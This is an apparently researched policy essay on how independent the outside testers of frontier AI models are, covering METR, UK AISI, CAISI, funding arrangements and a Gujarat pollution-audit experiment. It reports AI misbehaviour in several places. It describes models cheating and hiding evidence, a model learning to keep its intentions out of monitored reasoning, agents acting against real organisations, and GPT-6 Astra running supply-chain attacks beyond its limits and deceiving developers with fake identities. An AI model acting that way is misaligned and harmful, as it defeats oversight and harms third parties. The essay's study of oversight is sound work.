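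But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. The arrangement shows that a developer can give outsiders access to sensitive information without revealing its secrets to competitors, but readers have to trust METR's word that OpenAI did not use its veto to soften the findings.

#### False assurance

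A bad test can be worse than none if people become less careful after a model passes it. UK AISI has judged the science too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe, and METR's experience with Sol supports that judgment.

Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because it was easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch the model cheating and hiding the evidence, it would probably also catch something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

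About two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test where Sol had done so 48% of the time. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model better. But OpenAI also found that, when told to evade monitoring, Astra was better at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning, although it still seemed to struggle with this on complex tasks. According to METR, conventional pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its behaviour. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

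This seriously limits what most outside testing can do today. The developer's own tests have the same limit, so it is a poor reason to rely on them instead. It does give testers a reason to report exactly what they tried and found, rather than declare that a model has passed.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Outside tests can also find less danger than people feared. AI models do very well on written biology tests and beat experts on some of them. This has led to concern that a model could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work.

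The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

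Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference too small to mean anything on its own. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could also be due to chance. At nearly every intermediate step, more members of the AI group got that far. Using the combined data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

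The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a written test does not translate directly into practical help for a beginner. But so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It is also not evidence about current models, because the ones it tested were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

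Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and one of the senior authors worked for METR. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, funded the study together with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board that reviewed the design and authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers helped design and run the study. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

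Developers helped to pay for this trial and benefit from a finding of low risk, so the Cochrane review gives readers reason to treat the result with some of the caution they would apply to a drug company's trial. Several features of the trial reduce this concern. The researchers registered their main measure of success before they started, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers also reported the figures that suggest AI did help. Developers could still have influenced the trial, particularly the choice of question, but these precautions allow readers to see how much influence was possible.

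### Testers with their own biases

Testers have careers, friends and funders, and some have strong opinions about AI. Olson describes close ties between some safety organisations and the companies they assess. Many employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the models for research, and take money from funders who are particularly concerned about threats to human survival. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator for the industry, but sceptics point to many financial and personal connections between the two.

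These connections could distort results in opposite directions. A tester who hopes to keep a developer's goodwill may be too lenient, while one whose funders worry about human extinction may be too quick to see danger. These biases will not cancel out, since a tester might well exaggerate a distant risk that its funders care about and say little about a present one that would embarrass the developer.

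The objection that outsiders are biased is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to developers. It would justify leaving the testing to developers only if outsiders' biases were larger or harder to detect. Outsiders with different interests can also check each other, whereas a developer's staff all work for the same company. But if three organisations share funders and hire from the same companies, they might agree because they are right or because they have the same blind spots.

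### Delay and cost

The money and time needed for outside testing vary widely with the kind of test. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 each time it ran Astra through the private ARC-AGI-3 games, a trivial sum for a company the size of OpenAI. The novice trial needed a laboratory, eight weeks of daily sessions and paid participants, and the paper came out almost six months after the sessions ended. A developer required to wait for the results would have held back its model for nearly eight months from the start of the trial.

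A delay of that length would do real harm when a model is useful, for example by leaving defenders without its help in finding and repairing software flaws. But few people who favour outside testing want a laboratory trial before every release. The AI Security Institute has described a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first and only a worrying or surprising result leads to slower work by specialists. Studies with human participants help testers decide what score on a quick test should cause concern, and testers can apply that knowledge to many later models.

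Anthropic proposed something similar in its 2024 essay on third-party testing. Companies would first run a fast, broad, automated round of tests, which should err toward false alarms rather than missed dangers. If that round found a problem, a thorough second round would follow. The law would require testing only for the largest models, and would limit it to a small set of tests in areas where companies had poor incentives to police themselves.

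The essay is the fullest argument a developer has made for outside testing, and some of Anthropic's reasons are plainly self-interested. Anthropic feared that a major accident would provoke hasty, burdensome and ineffective rules, so it wanted sensible ones in place first. It also argued that national security is a natural place to start because governments have knowledge about weapons and attacks, some of it classified, that companies lack.

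Anthropic warned that industry-led groups tend to favour rules that are expensive to follow, which suits large firms. It thought that testers outside the big companies would reduce this risk of regulatory capture because they could assess models without relying on those companies' expertise. White House adviser David Sacks has criticised the companies' calls for oversight as regulatory capture, and Olson notes his concern that a slowdown agreed by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Both arguments may be right, since a pause negotiated by four large companies might well protect them from competition, while a public test that costs a small firm little would not. Anthropic accepted that even an accurate test would favour companies with more resources if it were hard to administer.

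Nobody has measured whether the benefits of outside testing outweigh its burdens, so the fifth premise is a matter of judgement. It is easiest to accept for quick tests of severe dangers in a few of the most capable models, because the tests are a small burden compared with the damage a mistake could do, and hardest to accept for a general duty to put every model through every kind of test. Slower research on subjects such as bias or privacy can continue after a model's release, so delay is hardly a problem, but the difficulty is who would do the research.

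### Hatheway's proposal for a network of institutes

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) responds to news in May that the Trump administration might create a group of officials and industry executives to plan government reviews of new models. Emma Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, objects that a review with no power to stop a release is not meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review should not help design it. She also thinks the intelligence agencies, which might conduct the reviews, would focus too narrowly on national security.

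She proposed a network of independent research institutes at universities or non-profit organisations, each with its own computing power and stable funding. The institutes would test models before and after release, try to reproduce companies' safety claims, and publish their methods and results. They would also examine subjects that matter to the public but get less attention from security agencies, such as data privacy, bias and the reliability of information. METR would be one example to follow, but Hatheway argues that it can't do the work alone.

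The proposal responds to a shortage of computing power and researchers outside industry. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Researchers who stay at universities often depend on companies for computing power, which can affect the questions they choose to study.

Hatheway responds to the fear that scrutiny would stifle innovation by arguing that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it widely, and cites an international survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey is evidence of a problem with trust, but it doesn't show that testing would solve it. Tests that found serious faults might justifiably make people warier. A stronger reply is that much of the institutes' work would take place after a system's release, so it would not delay the release.

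She suggests paying for the testing with philanthropy and government money, some of it from existing technology subsidies. She gives no total, so it is hard to judge whether this would be enough to buy the computing power and attract the staff. Mixing funders is sensible because each has its own interests. A government may prefer not to publish awkward results, as the US administration's treatment of its own testing centre has shown, and some critics already distrust testers who rely on philanthropists with strong views about AI.

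The network would need access to models as well as money. Hatheway acknowledges that developers often refuse full access to organisations they have no relationship with. A well-funded institute could test any model on public sale, and would probably learn a good deal. But it could not insist on seeing a model before release, or on getting the access to internal systems that METR thinks is necessary to detect hidden misbehaviour. Unless a law required developers to cooperate, the institutes would have to negotiate for access with the companies whose claims they were trying to check.

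## What makes a tester independent

A tester can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for everything it needs to do the work. Another may get generous access to a model precisely because the developer is paying. The word "independent" therefore means little until we know in what respect a tester is independent. Seven questions cover most of the ways in which a developer could influence a test:

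- Who chooses the tester?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who controls access to the model and the company's records?
- Who approves publication?
- Who can end the arrangement?
- Where did the testers work before, and where might they work next?

Few testers do well on all seven. UK AISI is publicly funded and designs its own tests, but it could do nothing when Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 to partners without letting the institute test it first. METR chose its own tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had to approve the resulting post. The findings were still useful, partly because METR told readers about this restriction.

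### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator's help (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

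The system already had rules against cheating. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

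All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the study, 233 of them entered a reformed system while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
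3. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of such a back-check, but not when it would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Late in the second year, the same agencies also visited a random sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with an outside measurement under both systems.

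Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the factories that had not chosen or paid them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than only replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

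The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues connect this with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they could not work out how much each contributed. They found some evidence that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect, but that evidence is weaker because it did not come from the random assignment. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

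### What AI testing can borrow from Gujarat

The most useful finding for AI is that the same people reported differently under different incentives. This suggests that a developer should not expect the public to trust a paid assessor on reputation alone. It also suggests that testers with potential conflicts of interest can do honest work if the arrangement gives them reason to.

Gujarat's older safeguards included certificates for auditors and a three-year limit, but more than a quarter of audits were still false. People who want more outside testing of AI often propose similar rules, such as having an official body accredit the testers or having developers change testers every few years. These rules may help, but in Gujarat they did not make up for letting each factory choose and pay its auditor.

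Back-checks should be easier for some AI tests than for factories. A second tester could rerun a random sample of the first tester's work on the same model, whereas a factory's emissions can change from day to day. The second tester would need the exact version of the model and the first tester's instructions, software and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, notes in a report on outside assessments that such material is often hard to obtain and that models do not give the same answer every time. A back-check would therefore have to allow for some ordinary variation. It could expose a made-up or careless result, but not a tester who had asked the wrong question and recorded the answer accurately.

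Several conditions in Gujarat have no equivalent in AI. The factories had legal limits for pollution and standard ways of measuring it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Andrew Strait, who recently left UK AISI, said that there were no universal standards for testing the safety and security of AI systems. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and a software security firm would not be qualified to assess a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Once each subject had enough qualified testers, a regulator could choose among them at random.

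The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI testing is legal power. A Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas an American AI developer can usually decline to be tested. The factories also had reason to cut pollution because the regulator punished serious breaches. More truthful reports on AI models would be valuable in themselves, but they might not make developers change anything if nobody could act on them.

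### METR's money and access

METR does best on payment. It says that donations fund its work and that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. METR does not state how much each donor gave, so readers cannot tell from its list how much its income grew in 2026 or whether it could keep operating without its largest supporter.

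METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule appears to have become stricter. In a forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

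METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to charge for the use of their models, so free tokens amount to free use. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and does not say how much they are worth. If a developer stopped providing tokens, METR could pay to use that developer's public models like any other customer. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model or to internal records unless the developer agreed.

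This need for access gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with developers, but it has not stopped METR from criticizing them publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR thought that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough, and that people answering such surveys tend to be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

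That review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something that could stop a major release, because the developer would then have much more to lose. Anthropic had also agreed to the review, and a developer that disliked criticism could avoid asking for one.

Control over publication also varies between METR projects. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, and METR's review discusses the redactions in the public version. This is a sensible compromise because an outsider can read the redacted passages while the company keeps them secret from the public. But the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement about them.

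METR (2026) sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality. The lowest level is public, and at the highest even METR's staff see only what they need. METR could hardly handle unreleased models without such rules, but they mean that outsiders cannot be sure they know about every relationship. METR does promise to disclose, in the relevant assessment, any conflict of interest that it cannot resolve.

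### For-profit testers and the developers' own scheme

Businesses also test AI models for paying clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the example of Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance, not how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary. A commercial tester may notice such gaps because its clients have to deal with the product's flaws, but it may also want to sell them a more thorough test.

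A for-profit tester's independence depends largely on who hires it. A developer that hires the firm usually pays it and defines the task, and can hire someone else next time. If a hospital hires the same firm to test a model the hospital is considering buying, the developer doesn't control the fee or the questions. But the firm will probably see only the commercial product, and the hospital may keep the results to itself. Neither arrangement gives the public an independent report, even if the testing is excellent.

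The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members use, or might use, outside assessors. It presents the practices as current and emerging, and does not require members to follow them. An assessor might do any of the following:

- confirm the developer's own work, by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion;
- test the model with different methods, which the assessor chooses, or try to break its safeguards;
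- supply expertise that the developer lacks, by designing tests for its internal use.

Assessors have the most freedom when they test by different methods. Designing a developer's internal tests may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to an outside check, because the assessor is not judging the developer's claim.

Under the scheme, developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how thorough the assessment should be, based partly on how close the model is to a dangerous level of ability. A limited check may be enough for a model far below that level. This seems an efficient use of scarce experts, but developers will often rely on their own tests to decide that a model is far below it. If those tests missed an ability, the assessor's check might be too limited to find it.

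| Question | METR | Firm hired by a developer | Assessor under the Forum's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | Developer, for work that needs special access | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Donors and public bodies; developers give free tokens | Developer | Left for future work |
| Who sets the questions? | Mostly METR | Mostly the developer | Assessor for some tests, developer for others |
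| Who controls access? | Developer, except for public models | Developer | Developer |
| Who approves publication? | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the contract | Left for future work |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Developer can withdraw special access | Developer | Developer decides when to use assessors |
| Where did staff work before? | Some at developers | Varies | Not addressed |

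METR looks only a little more independent than the others in the table, but payment and choice of questions matter a lot. A tester that does not need a developer's fee can publish criticism and still pay its staff. Even an assessor with little independence can find mistakes, such as a scoring error, when the developer wants to know about them. Independence matters most when the developer would prefer not to know about mistakes or to keep them from others.

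### Ties to effective altruism and to the companies

Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the companies they would be checking and to the effective altruism movement. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many consider a catastrophe caused by AI one of the world's most important problems. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing testing groups are too close to the leading companies.

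Her specific examples are of ties to AI companies. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, METR helped investigate. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

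The timing is a good answer to the charge that a board member's spouse investigated OpenAI. That answer would not apply to another investigation of OpenAI by the same person, who should now leave that work to colleagues. Such connections are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm. Experience at a developer helps a tester know where to look, but the tester may still have friends there or shares that are hard to sell.

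Effective altruists' concern about catastrophe could affect what they choose to test and how they interpret ambiguous results. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, observed that outside evaluators working with frontier developers seemed to focus exclusively on extreme risks. Most of the six organisations the paper listed in September 2023 studied subjects such as deception, cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems that copy themselves.

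That list is now three years old, but the criticism is still fair to raise with a tester. A group can honestly answer the questions it chooses and leave others unasked. The remedy would be to fund more testers with different interests, rather than to exclude people who worry about catastrophe. METR also does not always find cause for alarm. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

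Other people have proposed testers with no such ties. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A rival would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it would gain from a damaging result and from any secrets it learned. A former adviser to Trump proposed the well-known programmer John Carmack. Carmack is very able and might find faults that others miss, but he could hardly test every frontier model alone.

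### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay that METR could help vet his company's safety practices. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These promises became known as pledges to accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who have an ongoing place inside a developer and continuing access.

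This access could fix a serious weakness of ordinary pre-release testing, in which a tester may have only a week or two with a finished model. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read internal records and ask staff about odd results. That might provide the deep access METR thinks is necessary to detect hidden misbehaviour.

But the promises left the terms unclear. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting good practice for testers. He told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means", and that even his forum had questions about what Amodei and Altman wanted. He also asked whether evaluators would get enough access to investigate thoroughly while keeping their independence and credibility. The two companies intended to choose particular evaluators themselves, which settles one of the seven questions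 in the developers' favour.

Written terms would need to settle whether an evaluator can publish and when the company can dismiss them. An evaluator with a desk at the company and permission to read every training record, but no right to publish, would be a well-informed adviser to the company and do very little for the public. Even with a right to publish, an evaluator might hesitate to report something embarrassing if the company could dismiss them at a day's notice.

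Embedding could also weaken an evaluator's judgement without any pressure from management. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who spends a year with a safety team may come to see its problems as the team does. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives might overcome such attachments, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, far less time than an embedded evaluator would spend at a company.

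It is unclear whether either company had signed terms with an embedded evaluator by December. By November, METR had published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had made a claim about this that customers could not check. The assessment is evidence that METR's work on Anthropic continued after the pledge. But a single assessment does not amount to a permanent place in the company, and Anthropic had already let METR review its work before the pledge.

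### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records for that investigation. The two sides gave very different accounts of what the dismissals had to do with outside testers.

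Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

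Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement to The Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled information outside company procedures. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI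 safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

These accounts could each be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something outside that permission. OpenAI could have punished a real breach and also been glad to lose three outspoken critics. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The public statements provide none of this. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in detail, but its silence makes its account hard to test.

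The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. In a letter published on 8 October, they urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor models and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ.

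Whichever side is right in this dispute, a contract between a developer and a tester may not make employees feel free to talk to the tester. Testers learn a great deal from conversations with staff, who can explain which records matter and which results surprised them. Employees who do not know what they may say are safest saying as little as possible. Embedded evaluators would therefore need written rules on what staff can tell them, and employees would need some protection when they follow those rules. A developer could reasonably keep real trade secrets out of these conversations, but it should be able to explain the limits in advance.

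### Who should pay for testing

Developer fees are the simplest way to pay for testing. Developers have plenty of money and can spend more on tests as they release more models. But a tester who disappoints a client may lose the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many AI assessors are small and could easily come to rely on one company. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of the fraud that led to Enron's collapse.

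Research on credit ratings supports the concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Competition between testers may not help, since competition between auditors in Gujarat apparently pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly.

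Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, which they say is similar to the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who worked with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

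Of the common payment models, this is the closest to the central pool in Gujarat, and it would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly tester directly. But the companies together would still provide most of the money. If contributions were voluntary, a developer angered by a report could stop paying, and the largest developers could threaten to leave together. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money, so the early choice of rules and managers would need particular scrutiny. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested a consortium with both developers and evaluators as members, which raises a similar concern about who would have the deciding vote. A fund also does not guarantee access, since it could hire an excellent tester and then wait months for a developer to supply the model.

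A tester funded by philanthropy can criticise developers without risking its income, and can do work that no company would pay for. Donors have already funded some work that one might expect governments to pay for. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports grants of $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research. Both groups were developing tests of AI manipulation that the EU's AI Office needed to enforce the AI Act. The grants may well have sped up enforcement, but they also let private donors decide which parts of the law got attention first.

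Another weakness of philanthropy is its dependence on a few large donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and runs mathematics tests for models. Coefficient Giving had also given it $8.5 million in April 2025. A donor of that size can have influence without giving any instructions, because an organisation that plans its staff around such a grant will find it hard to ignore what the donor cares about, and may have to shrink quickly if the donor's priorities change.

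Public money comes from taxpayers, who have an interest in both useful AI and safe AI. A legislature can commit it for several years and legally require developers to cooperate. METR's support from UK AISI and its European contract show that governments can also pay outside testers. But governments also have their own interests. The British government wants investment from the companies whose models it tests, and the White House has stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments. A tester that relied on either government might avoid results that embarrassed officials, just as a contractor avoids results that embarrass its client.

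Combining these sources would reduce the risk that any one funder could silence a tester, as long as none supplied most of the money. This seems possible, judging by METR's list of supporters, but outsiders cannot tell how evenly its funding is spread without knowing the amounts. Publishing them would take little effort and would let readers judge. Developers could contribute through a pool whose managers they did not appoint, with payments fixed by law so that a company could not stop paying after a bad report.

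## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Taxpayers pay for UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither needs fees from developers to stay open. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

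A government testing institute depends on developers for access to their models, and it answers to politicians who may want investment from those developers or prefer to avoid bad news. In 2026, UK AISI's main difficulty was getting access to models, while CAISI's was the US government.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Centre within NIST, in the Commerce Department; no statute sets out its duties |
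| Budget | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, inferred from press reports | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | About 100 | Less than a third as many |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with five developers |
| Power over release | None | None |
| Publication | Regular reports on named models | Model assessments halted in June 2026 and still halted in November |

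UK AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. In the United States, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to the centre.

The American government has some power over releases. In 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but Transformer describes the government's testing centre as only peripherally involved in these decisions. UK AISI seems to have more influence inside its own government, but the developers whose models it most needs to test are American.

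### Why the reported budget ratios differ

The Associated Press reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer says British funding is almost six times American funding. The ratios differ because the two outlets count the American money differently.

If the $10 million that Congress provided is one-eighth of the British budget, the British budget is about $80 million. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covers two years, so it brings the centre's money for 2026 to about $15 million. A British budget almost six times that size would be a little under $90 million. Exchange rates, rounding or different financial years could explain the remaining gap between the two British figures.

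The $15 million figure is the better guide to what the centre could spend in 2026, but the loan runs out and a loan normally has to be repaid, so $10 million better reflects what the centre can count on.

The New York Times gives a much larger British figure, £360 million (about $480 million), without stating how many years it covers. At $80 million to $90 million a year, that sum would last between five and six years. It is probably a total for several years, so comparing it with the centre's annual $10 million would give a misleading ratio of 48 to one.

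The difference in size may affect what each body finds. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. It still rates the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. Funding may not fully explain the gap, since the centre could have passed findings to the developers or to security agencies without public credit.

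### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI's 2026 website posts also include evaluations of other named models, studies of how models cheat in tests, and free software for other testers.

AISI's reports give readers reasons to doubt its own results. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes many caveats in the institute's December report on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. The network was small and unlike those of most organisations, and no human defenders were watching it. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than the testers intended. A developer or minister who wanted an impressive headline might have left out the router mistake.

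The institute also disclosed a serious failure of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, and some of the agents had taken what AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later described changes to its security, and in October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had acted this way. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reports that a private cybersecurity tester had a similar incident.

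These disclosures are good evidence that UK AISI can publish embarrassing material, but not of how much it withholds. When the institute's red team showed The New York Times how it could get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. The institute shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. Keeping the details private seems right until the flaw is fixed. But the chatbot's customers could not know that its safeguards had failed, and a developer has less reason to fix a problem quickly when the public doesn't know about it.

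### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

On 28 September, UK AISI published results from tests it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. It gave the model a security task in a simulation and set limits on which systems the model could attack. The testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

In a simulation that touched no real systems, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack outside the permitted limits in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

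In OpenAI's internal test, the older model, Sol, had often gone beyond its authorised target, while the newer one, Astra, never had. In the government's test, Astra behaved much worse than Sol. The results may both be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

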